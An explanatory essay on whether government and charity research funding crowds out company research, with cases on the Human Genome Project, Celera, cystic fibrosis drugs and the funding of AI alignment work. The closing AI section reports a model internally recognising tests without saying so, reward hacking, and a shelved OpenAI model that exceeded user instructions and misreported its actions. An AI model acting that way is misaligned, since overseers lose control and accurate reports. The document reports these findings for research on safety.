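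One reason for the difference is that the NIH study measures the combined effect of everything a grant produces, while the study of established companies estimates the effects separately. A grant may train a scientist whom a company hires, and also lead to a university patent that discourages the company's own work. This difference in method probably explains only part of the gap. Together, 10 percent more doctorates and 10 percent more university patents increase company patents by about 0.8 percent, far below the 4.4 percent that the NIH study found for 10 percent more funding.

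The NIH study also allowed more time for discoveries to show up in company patents, since it could link a patent to an article published many years earlier. The study of established companies gives such old articles little weight.

The NIH study includes startups and private firms as well as publicly traded ones. Firms with more than 500 employees accounted for most of the additional patents, so the increase cannot be explained mainly by startups gaining from university research while established companies lost.

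A university discovery often creates more work for a drug company than it replaces. A university may patent a promising compound, but someone still has to pay for years of testing before patients can use it. Arora and colleagues suggest that established drug companies complete this development by working with universities or by investing in startups and buying them. In an industry where a university invention is closer to a finished product, a startup may be able to sell it without an established company's help, which gives that company less reason to do its own research.

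## The Human Genome Project and Celera

In the late 1990s, the public Human Genome Project and a company, Celera Genomics, raced to sequence the entire human genome. The public project gave its results away, while Celera planned to sell access to its own. Public funding did not stop Celera from entering, and Celera used a great deal of public data in its first draft of the genome. Celera's entry also seems to have sped up the public project, so private research may have raised public spending as well as responded to it.

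### Private gene databases and Merck's response

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, and sequencing means finding their order. The Human Genome Project formally began in 1990, and its organizers expected to need 15 years to sequence about 3 billion bases. American funding rose from $86.7 million in 1990 to $303.8 million in 1998, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*. The often-quoted total of $3 billion also covers research on mice, yeast and other organisms, new technology, and ethics. Sequencing the human genome took only a small fraction of that total, which makes it a poor figure to compare with Celera's costs.

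Companies began by looking only for genes, a shortcut because genes make up only a small part of human DNA. Scientists can find them by copying the messages that cells produce from active genes. Craig Venter, then a scientist at the NIH, used this method to sequence fragments of thousands of genes. In 1991 the NIH began applying for patents on the fragments, arguing that companies would not develop products without exclusive rights. But the companies were unenthusiastic, and the Patent Office rejected the claims (Eisenberg 1996, *Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics*).

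Eisenberg's account doesn't fit well with David and Hall's view that the NIH was trying to keep a company from owning the discoveries. The NIH applied for its patents before the main private databases existed and defended them as a help to industry.

Venter left the NIH in 1992 to run a nonprofit institute with money from private backers. The same backers started a company, Human Genome Sciences, which sold the drug company SmithKline Beecham three years of exclusive access to its gene database for $125 million. A competitor, Incyte, sold access to anyone who would pay. Pfizer and Upjohn each agreed to pay Incyte about $20 million to $25 million, including purchases of Incyte shares.

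The drug industry was angry that the proposed terms for using the database from Venter's institute excluded scientists at other companies, according to Hoke's *Misguided Expectations*. In September 1994 the drug company Merck announced it would pay Washington University in St. Louis to sequence gene fragments and publish them as it went. The project soon released 366,592 fragments, and BioWorld reported that these represented 50,605 genes. Later research found fewer than 30,000 human genes, which means many of the fragments must have come from the same genes.

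Merck spent less than $10 million, according to Eisenberg. The university already had a publicly funded sequencing center, and other suppliers charged Merck very little because the results would be open. Merck's director of science policy told the journalist Charles Craig that the company considered gene sequences a research tool. Merck made its money from drugs, so it lost little by giving the sequences away. Open data also made it harder for another company to control the tools Merck needed.

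Several genomics companies dismissed the plan as too late to do them much harm, according to BioCentury's *Merck's move met with disdain* (1994). Eisenberg expected free data to eventually reduce the value of the private databases, but demand held up at first. Seven of Incyte's first eight subscribers signed up after Merck's announcement. The private databases were larger and better annotated, and could include everything in the public one. By early 1996 Incyte had added nearly 200,000 public sequences to more than 383,000 of its own, BioWorld reported.

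Earlier public spending on the university's sequencing center may have attracted up to $10 million from Merck. But if Merck would otherwise have bought a $20 million subscription from Incyte, and Incyte would have spent most of that on sequencing, total private research may have fallen.

### The daily release of public data

In 1991 the project's American funders told scientists to release data within six months. In February 1996 the leaders of the international project met in Bermuda and agreed to release sequences much faster, with some centers posting longer stretches automatically every day. The National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of the NIH that ran its share of the project, says that in April 1997 it began requiring its large-scale sequencing centers to release any assembled stretch of at least 2,000 bases within 24 hours.

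One purpose of the agreement, according to its text in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, was to stop the publicly funded centers from exploiting the data before anyone else could. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the policy to scientists studying a small worm, who shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work. The policy conflicted with rules in Germany, Japan and France that encouraged the commercial use of public research. But the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, supported daily release and paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing.

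The rule made companies' own research cheaper, because they could use the public data immediately and for free. But it also meant they could charge for a sequence only until the public project reached it.

### Celera's entry and the public project's response

In May 1998 Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a new company, soon called Celera, that would sequence the whole human genome within three years. They expected this to cost $200 million to $250 million.

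Both sides used shotgun sequencing, which breaks DNA into random fragments, reads them, and has a computer join those that overlap. The public project first divided the genome into large pieces, worked out where each belonged, and then broke up one piece at a time. Celera skipped the mapping and broke up the whole genome at once. This was faster but riskier, because human DNA contains many repeated sequences, which could lead the computer to join fragments from different places. To reduce such errors, Celera read both ends of longer pieces whose approximate length it knew.

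Later in 1998 the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised an earlier, less accurate draft. The table shows NHGRI spending in millions of dollars, excluding research in the institute's own laboratories.

| Fiscal year | Research centers | Research project grants | Total, including other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 53.1 | 77.6 | 145.2 |
| 1998 | 71.5 | 84.0 | 171.5 |
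| 1999 | 138.8 | 66.4 | 226.7 |
| 2000 | 166.7 | 74.7 | 271.0 |

Spending on research centers, which included the big sequencing laboratories, nearly doubled in fiscal year 1999. That year began in October 1998, five months after Celera's announcement. The Wellcome Trust responded within days of the announcement, saying it would roughly double its support for British sequencing.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) reports that many observers credited Celera with the acceleration. The U.S. Department of Energy instead credits rapid advances in technology. Better sequencing machines were reaching both sides, and Congress was increasing the whole NIH budget by about 15 percent a year. A fall in project grants also offset about a quarter of the extra money for centers in 1999. Still, the institute's total grew by 32 percent, about twice as fast as the NIH budget. Faster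 machines also don't easily explain why the public project decided to publish a rough draft first, when it had earlier aimed for a nearly perfect sequence. Celera probably sped up the public project, though by less than the full two years.

On June 26, 2000, Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American public project, joined President Clinton at the White House to announce that both sides had a draft. The two sides published their drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing human DNA, while the public project continued until April 2003.

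Celera let academic scientists use its data for free if they agreed not to redistribute or commercialize it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities that wanted fuller access paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a license. The customers knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said three drug companies "didn't want to wait for it."

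Celera's subscription business did not last long. Venter left in January 2002 as the company turned toward developing drugs. In 2005 Celera stopped selling subscriptions and gave its human sequence to a public database. It later made diagnostic tests.

### How much Celera depended on public research

Celera's scientists had planned to read each base ten times on average, because repeated readings correct errors and fill gaps. For the 2001 draft they read each base about 5.1 times. They downloaded the public project's data, cut it into short pieces and added it to their own, which brought the average to about eight.

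Three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued in 2002 that because Celera's 2001 draft used public data, it was not an independent success for the company's method. The pieces of public data overlapped so regularly that a computer could use them to reconstruct the longer sequences they came from. Celera's scientists replied that their software had not used the data in this way, and in 2004 they published an assembly based only on the company's own readings. That assembly is good evidence that the method could work alone, but the 2001 draft still used public data.

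The figures in this dispute over scientific credit also bear on crowding out. Celera did about half the sequencing it had planned, partly because it could get the rest for free, so public research displaced some private research. But the free data may also have made investors more willing to back Celera, since they could expect it to finish sooner and at lower cost. If Celera would not have existed without the public project, then the project crowded in all of Celera's spending, even though the company spent less than it would have on a complete sequence of its own.

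The public sector's contribution to Celera's methods is less clear. Venter had developed his approach to finding genes at the NIH, so public money had helped train Celera's leader. But private money paid for most of the work on the automated sequencing machine, according to the National Research Council's *Case Studies* (1997). Leroy Hood's group at the California Institute of Technology built the prototype. The NIH and the National Science Foundation turned down Hood's proposals for work on instruments, and 19 companies declined to invest before Applied Biosystems agreed in return for an exclusive license. Applied Biosystems, which later became part of Celera's founder, Perkin-Elmer, also sold machines to the public project. The biotechnology company Cetus developed another essential technique, a way to make many copies of a piece of DNA.

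### Whether public funding discouraged private sequencing

American public funding for the project more than tripled between 1990 and 1998, yet private companies kept entering the field. Public funding therefore did not displace all private sequencing, but it could still have displaced some. The same advances in technology attracted both public and private money, and companies might have invested more if they could have kept their data exclusive for longer. Other companies may have stayed out because they expected the public project to publish first, and there is no way to count them.

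The clearest sign of displacement came after Celera published its draft. The company had little reason to pay for the remaining work, because the public project was about to finish the sequence and make it free to everyone. Public research thus replaced work that a company might otherwise have done.

The race also shows why studies that relate public spending to private spending can confuse cause and effect. David and Hall note that company research can influence government budgets, but leave this out to keep their model simple. In data on genome research, Celera's investment and the public increase after 1998 would appear together. An economist could easily report this as crowding in, even if the public increase was a response to Celera.

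### Later research on Celera's genes

Whether a public project or a company does the research can matter even if total spending is the same. Williams studied how Celera's contracts affected later work on the genes it had sequenced. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were available only from Celera for up to two years after its 2001 draft. The public project sequenced these genes itself and released the sequences in 2002 or 2003.

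The table compares them with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome | Celera genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of scientific articles, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least weak evidence by 2009 linking the gene to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| Strong evidence of such a link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

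Part of the gap reflects differences between the genes rather than the contracts. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, such as the one that causes Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Scientists had also published fewer articles about them before 2001. Adjusting for those earlier articles reduces the gap in later articles from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

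Williams therefore also followed each gene over time. While Celera's contracts applied, a gene had about 0.11 fewer articles a year than would otherwise be expected, compared with an average of 0.24 for all genes. Publications rose in the first year after the public project released a gene and stayed higher. If scientists had only been holding back finished articles until the contracts ended, publications would have surged briefly instead.

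Another comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications do not predict which genes were released first. Scientists soon published about as often on both groups, but for most of the following years they knew less about the genes released in 2003. The results are consistent with a permanent one-year delay in knowledge about these genes.

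Williams concludes that the contracts reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Williams's estimate of about 1,400 lost articles and 40 lost diagnostic tests uses the unadjusted gaps. The adjusted gaps imply about 550 articles and 24 tests. Scientists may have worked on other genes instead, which would make the loss to research as a whole smaller.

The contracts discouraged academic scientists, even though they could use the data for free, because they had to accept Celera's terms before seeing the data and the terms were not always clear. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies usually negotiated a license only after they had spent money developing a product, when they were in a weak position to bargain. To negotiate, they also had to reveal their idea to Celera, which was developing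 products of its own.

Celera may still have done more good than harm. Only 6 percent of genes were under its contracts, so if these genes were of average importance, a 25 percent reduction in research on them would amount to about 1.5 percent of research on all genes. Getting the sequences of the other 94 percent even a few months earlier could easily have been worth more. Williams suggests that a government could have had both earlier sequencing and open access by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

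### Why gene patents had no similar effect

Celera also applied for gene patents, which were separate from its contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019) found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation* that, unlike the contracts, gene patents had on average no substantial effect on later scientific research or commercial investment.

Sampat and Williams matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later research on the same genes. Patented genes were already more valuable before the patent, so a simple comparison with other genes would make patents look better than they are. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences in how strict patent examiners are, since similar applications can have different results partly by luck.

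The most likely reason for the difference is how scientists got the data. A patent application eventually makes a gene's sequence public, and anyone can read it without signing a contract. Academic scientists can often ignore the patent, since companies seldom sue them. Celera's terms, however, applied to every user from the moment they opened the data. The two studies also used different comparison groups. Sampat and Williams compared patented genes with genes in rejected applications, which had also spent years under review, when nobody knew whether a patent would follow. If that uncertainty discouraged research on both groups equally, their comparison would not detect it. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that anyone could use freely from the start.

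## Foundations and charities as research funders

Most charities are small compared with the governments and companies in their fields, although the Wellcome Trust was rich enough to affect the pace of the race to sequence the human genome. Economists have studied in some detail how donors respond to government spending, but they know very little about how companies respond to charities. The direct evidence is mainly a statistical study of British medical research, a comparison of two diseases, and the history of one charity that backed a very successful group of drugs.

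### How much charities spend

*Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research* (Sussex, Feng and colleagues, 2016) estimates that British charities spent £1.2 billion on medical research in 2012, the government £2.2 billion and drug companies £4.2 billion.

Charities' share is smaller at American universities. Nonprofits paid for 5 to 6 percent of academic science between 2010 and 2014, and the federal government paid for 63 percent (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016, *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*). Murray, in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, puts philanthropy's share at almost 30 percent for researchers at leading universities. The figures probably differ partly because Lanahan and colleagues count income from past gifts as the universities' own money.

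A charity can still be the largest nonprofit or public funder in a narrow field. The main American charity for cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, spent an average of $231 million a year between 2008 and 2017, including spending by its drug development arm. The NIH spent $84 million a year on the disease over the same period (Farooq, Mogayzel and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of US Federal and Foundation Funding of Research*). Even this charity's spending is small beside the revenue of Vertex, which makes the leading cystic fibrosis drugs and reported $11.02 billion in product revenue for 2024 (Vertex, 2025).

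### When funders care only about the total

The standard model of voluntary giving comes from the economist Peter Warr and, later, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. It assumes donors care how much money a cause receives but not who provides it. Payne (2009), in *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?*, explains the model's main prediction that if the government taxes such donors and spends the money on the same cause, they will cut their donations dollar for dollar.

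Suppose two foundations each have $90 million a year to divide between research on one disease and their other causes. Each tries to make the following product as large as possible:

(money left for its other causes) × (total research on the disease)

Moving a dollar into research increases the product of the research total and a foundation's remaining money as long as the research total is the smaller amount. Each foundation therefore gives until the two amounts are equal. If both give $30 million, the research total is $60 million and each has $60 million left, so neither wants to change.

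The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens when either the government or a new funder provides $30 million. The government raises the money by taxing each foundation $15 million.

| | At first | Government taxes the foundations | New funder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending by each foundation | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Research spending by government or new funder | 0 | 30 | 30 |
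| Total research | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Money each foundation has left for other causes | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The tax changes only who pays. The new funder's $30 million increases total research spending by $10 million, because the foundations cut their own research spending by $20 million, equivalent to a multiplier of −0.67. They would cut it by the full $30 million if they wanted exactly $60 million of research and saw no value in more. The displaced money goes to the foundations' other causes, so how much the new funder should mind depends on what those causes are.

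Several things can weaken or reverse this result. One is that a foundation can't cut its giving below zero. If the government taxed each foundation $40 million and spent the $80 million on the disease, both would stop giving, but total research spending would rise from $60 million to $80 million. And if neither foundation had been funding the disease, a new funder would have no giving to displace.

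Donors may get satisfaction from giving, which economists call "warm glow", so someone else's money is not a perfect replacement for their own. Companies have a more practical reason to keep spending, because their own research brings them patents, products and experienced staff. Charitable funding is most likely to displace a company's spending when the company wants a result to exist but does not need to own it. Merck, for example, paid for public gene sequences, but would have had little reason to if a charity had already paid for the same ones.

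Finally, the model assumes that the funders' projects are interchangeable. If one foundation pays for laboratory work and the other for clinical trials, laboratory discoveries may give the second foundation better drugs to test and lead it to spend more.

### How donors respond to government money

Estimates for charities in general range from heavy displacement to none. In a study of more than 8,000 social service charities, Andreoni and Payne found that an extra government dollar reduced private donations by about 72 cents. Payne reports that donors' own decisions explained at most 30 percent of the fall. The rest occurred because charities put less effort into fundraising once they had a grant, an effect the simple model leaves out.

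The results also depend on the method. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2016) combined earlier estimates and found that for each extra dollar of government support, donations fell by an average of 64 cents in experiments but rose by 6 cents in other kinds of data. Participants in an experiment usually know what the government has contributed, as the model assumes, while ordinary donors may not. But real-world data can hide displacement, because growing need may lead both governments and donors to give more. *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts?* (Dokko, 2007) reduced this problem by studying a large cut in federal arts funding that followed a change in control of Congress. It found that private donations replaced 60 cents to a dollar of each dollar lost.

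Government grants could attract donations to research because few donors can judge a scientist's work. Donors may treat a grant as a sign of quality, much as investors might with a small-business award. Payne found that donations rose with federal research money at research-intensive universities and fell at other institutions. According to Picker, in *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R and D*, Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood estimated that each federal dollar for life sciences brought universities another 33 cents from non-federal sources. They found a larger effect at lower-ranked universities, where a sign of quality should matter more. This is hard to reconcile with Payne's result, although Payne measured donations and they measured all non-federal research money.

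The often-cited *Does Federal Funding “Crowd In” Private Funding of Science?* (Diamond, 1999) found no sign that federal money had crowded out private funding of science. Diamond concluded that, if further research supported this finding, private funders could not be expected to replace lost federal money. The study provides little evidence about charities, although later writers have cited it as evidence about donors. David and colleagues describe the private funding it examined as industry spending on basic research. They report that this spending rose roughly in proportion to federal spending, but point out that Diamond did not use instruments to remove the influence of the business cycle or of changes in federal budgets. Diamond called the estimate preliminary.

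Lanahan and colleagues could look at nonprofit funding separately, using data on 3,460 science departments or similar units at 266 American universities. A 1 percent increase in federal funding was associated with a 0.41 percent increase in nonprofit funding and a 0.47 percent increase in company funding. Because nonprofits spend so much less than the government, their increase amounts to only about 4 cents per additional federal dollar. Lanahan and colleagues do not claim that the federal money caused the increase. They use earlier funding levels as instruments, but an improving department may attract more money from all funders for several years.

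The study of sudden federal cuts by Babina and colleagues is better evidence of cause, and it suggests the opposite, because private funders replaced part of the lost money. That private money came from companies as well as nonprofits, so the study does not separate the charities' response from the companies'.

In 2013, Shah, Sussex and Hernandez-Villafuerte asked 401 British adults to imagine that the government had cut its cancer research budget from £150 million to £50 million (*Government and charity funding of cancer research*, 2015). Respondents tended to say they would give more to cancer charities, but most hardly changed their answers. The questions were hypothetical, and they told people what the government was spending, whereas many donors would not notice a real cut.

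### Charities and company research in Britain

Nobody seems to have used the methods that economists have applied to public grants, such as those based on funding cutoffs, to study how companies respond to charity money. The closest evidence comes from Sussex and colleagues, who compared research spending by charities, government and drug companies in ten disease areas between 1982 and 2012. They looked for a stable long-run relationship between the three, allowing for worldwide drug sales.

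One study found that a 1 percent increase in charity research spending was associated with a 0.21 percent increase in company research spending, compared with 0.66 percent for the same increase in government spending. At 2012 spending levels, that is about 72 pence of additional company research for each extra pound from charities and £1.26 for each extra pound from government. The charity estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 pence to £1.30.

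The data are a more serious problem. Drug companies did not report their British research spending by disease, so Sussex and colleagues divided the national total according to how many scientific articles company researchers published on each disease. They also had no figures for most charities before 1992, so they filled in the missing decade by assuming smooth growth.

The results also suggest that charities follow companies. When company spending on a disease was 10 percent above the level implied by its long-run relationship with the other funders' spending, charity spending rose by about 1.4 percent the next year. Some of the apparent crowding in may therefore be charities moving into areas that companies already found promising. A scientific breakthrough that attracted all three kinds of funder would also look like crowding in.

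### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

In 1989 scientists funded partly by the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation found the gene that causes the disease. Almost a decade later, no drug in development addressed the underlying defect. Companies saw little profit in a market of about 30,000 American patients. The foundation's president, Robert Beall, decided to pay companies directly, an approach known as venture philanthropy. Only two companies returned his calls, according to the foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*.

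In 2000 the foundation committed $40 million to one of them, Aurora Biosciences, whose robots could test thousands of chemical compounds a day on cells. Vertex bought Aurora the next year for $592 million (Terry 2015, *How Vertex’s Long-Term $500K Gamble Paid Off with a $30 Billion Return*). The foundation eventually paid about $150 million toward the project in return for royalties on the sales of any resulting drugs.

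US regulators approved the first drug, Kalydeco, in 2012. It worked only for patients with particular mutations. Two more drugs, Orkambi and Symdeko, helped additional patients, and Trikafta, approved in 2019, treats far more people than the earlier drugs. The foundation sold most of its royalty rights for $3.3 billion in 2014. It sold the rest in 2020 for $575 million, plus a possible $75 million more.

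The first payment probably led to research that would not otherwise have happened then. Few companies were interested, and a scientist who worked at Aurora told a newspaper that the foundation's request was "unusual" and "unprecedented" (*Are risks worth the rewards when nonprofits act like venture capitalists?*, preserved by News Sniffer). The royalties may also have helped, because a company that must give up part of its future sales has less reason to accept money for a project it would fund itself, whereas an ordinary grant costs it nothing.

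The foundation provided more than money. Its later president, Preston Campbell, credited the program's success partly to laboratory tests on patients' cells, and to a patient registry and a network of clinics that made trials possible (*Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress* (2018)). These resources lowered the cost of research for any company working on the disease, so companies may have responded more to the whole program than they would have to a similar sum in cash.

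None of this gives a multiplier, because nobody knows what Vertex would have done without the foundation. It might never have worked on the disease, or it might have started a few years later and paid for everything itself. Vertex may also have diverted money from other research, such as the hepatitis C drugs it was developing at the time. The foundation's later payments are the most likely to have replaced Vertex's money, because by then the company had its own reasons to continue.

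The $3.3 billion reflects expected sales of drugs with very high prices, so it does not settle the matter either. Kalydeco cost some patients' insurers up to $373,000 a year, according to Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* (2014). The sale could also have displaced other charitable money. Donors were giving the foundation about $130 million a year and might reasonably have concluded that it no longer needed them.

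### Why one success is not an average

The foundation backed several companies, including Vertex. By July 2013 it had committed $315 million to companies, including Pfizer, Sanofi and Proteostasis Therapeutics, according to Proto (2013). Philanthropy Roundtable's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* puts the eventual total at $450 million. An estimate of the program's effect would have to include all the projects it funded, and an estimate for venture philanthropy in general would have to include the charities whose drugs failed.

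The foundation also had an unusually good starting point, because it knew which gene was responsible and needed drugs to correct the defect. DeGennaro, who advises other nonprofits on venture philanthropy, tells them the approach is probably wrong for a charity that still has a basic scientific problem to solve.

Most disease charities do not invest in companies. In a recent study of charities in the TRAIN research network, just over 10 percent reported such investments. McCoy, one of the researchers, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that the study had not measured how often the investments succeed. McCoy's impression was that many had produced modest successes but few had produced one as large as the one in cystic fibrosis, and that charities often report money invested or partnerships formed instead of new treatments.

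Charities' own figures for the further funding their grants attract can mislead in the same way. For each dollar the Tourette Syndrome Association of America has awarded since 2003, researchers received $10 of government money for the next stage of their work, according to *The involvement of rare disease patient organisations in therapeutic innovation*. But if a charity picks good scientists, they will win other grants even if its own money makes no difference.

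Some venture funds choose projects that are well advanced. The Foundation Fighting Blindness created one with more than $70 million, which prefers companies within 18 months of starting trials to test whether a treatment works (*Implementation of a registry and open access genetic testing program*). Choosing such projects improves the odds of a treatment, but it also raises the risk of displacing private investors, who are more likely to be interested by then.

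### Cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease

Comparing diseases depends less on picking a success. Farooq and colleagues compared cystic fibrosis with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Sickle cell disease affects about three times as many Americans, but its charities have much less money.

| | Cystic fibrosis | Sickle cell disease |
|---|---|---|
| American patients | 30,000 | 90,000 |
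| Charity spending per year, 2008–2017 | $231 million | $9 million |
| NIH spending per year, 2008–2017 | $84 million | $76 million |
| New company-funded trials per year, 2008–2018 | 15.6 | 6.8 |
| All new trials per year, 2008–2018 | 27 | 24 |
| New drugs approved, 2008–2018 | 4 | 1 |

Companies paid for more than twice as many trials of cystic fibrosis treatments as of sickle cell treatments, and the difference in NIH spending is too small to be an obvious explanation. This pattern is consistent with charities crowding in company research. The total number of trials was similar for the two diseases because government, universities and foundations paid for more of the sickle cell trials, perhaps to make up for the lack of company interest.

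But the two diseases differ in other ways that matter to companies. Most Americans with sickle cell disease have Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, which may lead companies to expect lower prices. The charity figures also include spending on patient care. Part of the gap in charity money resulted from successful drugs, since spending by the cystic fibrosis charities rose from $171 million in 2014 to $487 million in 2016, after the foundation sold its royalties.

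## Who pays for AI alignment research

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, spends far more on AI safety than any other foundation, much as one charity did on cystic fibrosis research. It made about $400 million of public grants in 2025, more than six times as much as the next largest foundation. AI companies also do much of this research, but no reliable public figure exists for their spending on it, so it is unclear whether companies or foundations pay for more.

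### What alignment research includes

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, to prevent harmful side effects, and to keep the systems under human control, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Companies and independent groups often work on the same research agendas within the field.

**Interpretability** is the study of how an AI model works internally. While a model such as Anthropic's Claude is running, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in words and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The more accurately the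 second copy recovers the numbers, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal state reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these cases in other ways.

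Outside the large AI companies, the startup Goodfire also works on alignment. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors that use a model's internal state to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing its task properly. Because Goodfire is a company, research it funds itself counts as private research.

Universities and nonprofits also do alignment research. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Northeastern University and the nonprofit EleutherAI were among those who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Some projects are hard to classify as either company or outside research. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a tool for reading the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning. Ayonrinde led the work in Anthropic's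 fellowship program, but the code is public and an outside platform, Neuronpedia, hosts a demonstration.

**Scalable oversight** means supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that much of its internal alignment work goes into methods that can keep pace as models become more capable. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

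**Training methods** are a third shared interest. Anthropic's alignment team develops methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, according to Anthropic's *Alignment*. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

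### Foundations and governments

Most published figures cover AI safety as a whole, which also includes policy, security and the training of new researchers. The table therefore overstates spending on alignment research, except in the row for The Alignment Project, a British fund.

| Funder | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | About $400 million in 2025 | Total of 226 public grants from two of its funds |
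| Coefficient Giving, technical team only | $140 million in 2025 | The Counterfactual, a newsletter |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | A staff member's statement |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025 | The foundation's announcement |
| The Alignment Project | Over £27 million in its first round | UK AI Security Institute |

The $140 million for technical safety probably better reflects Coefficient Giving's research spending, although technical safety is broader than alignment. The Counterfactual reports that only three grant investigators handled all of that money. The $400 million excludes grants that Coefficient Giving does not make public. Longview mostly advises other donors, so some of its total could also be counted in those donors' totals.

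Funding is growing quickly. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Coefficient Giving may spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, but that is a forecast.

The OpenAI Foundation could become larger than any of these funders. It holds $180 billion of equity, according to The Counterfactual, and had announced $130 million in grants by mid-2026. Its interests include biosecurity and the life sciences as well as AI model safety. It is hard to classify as either outside funding or private research because it is a nonprofit whose wealth depends on the value of OpenAI.

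Government funding is harder to add up. Announcements through June 2026 come to about $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute and $74 million for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Canada has announced about $37 million, and the US National Science Foundation and Australia about $20 million each. These total roughly $310 million, less than Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 alone, even though the government money covers several years.

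### Staff and spending at AI companies

Staff numbers are the best available starting point for estimating what companies spend. In 2025, organizations' websites and other online sources suggested that about 620 people, counted as full-time positions, worked on technical AI safety, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. By this count, only about 15 percent worked at these four companies.

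These numbers are almost certainly too low. They include 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* reports more than 100 technical staff, some of whom may work on other things. The Anthropic paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has 20 authors, which is half the number counted for the whole company. The count also leaves out many university researchers who do similar work without calling it AI safety.

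Estimates for individual research agendas are just as rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on "pragmatic" interpretability, which looks for practical uses instead of a complete account of how models work. That total includes people at both companies and universities.

The staff numbers allow a crude estimate of company spending. The Counterfactual reports that most senior researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. At that rate, 90 people would cost $45 million to $90 million. If the true number of staff were five times as high, the cost would be $225 million to $450 million, more than Coefficient Giving's technical team spent in 2025. Neither estimate includes computing, which could easily be a large expense. The uncertainty matters because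 converting an elasticity into a multiplier requires the ratio of company spending to outside funding.

Companies could afford to spend much more on alignment research. Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing. One percent of that cash would be more than three times Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants for 2025.

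### Why companies pay for it

Companies fund alignment research partly because it makes their products easier to sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that customers avoid using AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behavior. Some customers, such as mortgage lenders, may also be legally required to explain their decisions, which they cannot do if they don't know how a model reached its answer. Better interpretability could allow companies to sell AI for these uses.

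Alignment problems can also keep a company from releasing a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026)). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done (IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026)). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026)).

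OpenAI had designed the model to do more complex tasks with less human help, so a tendency to exceed instructions made it a worse product as well as a less safe one. A company in this position has a commercial reason to pay for research into what went wrong, whether or not a foundation is funding similar work.

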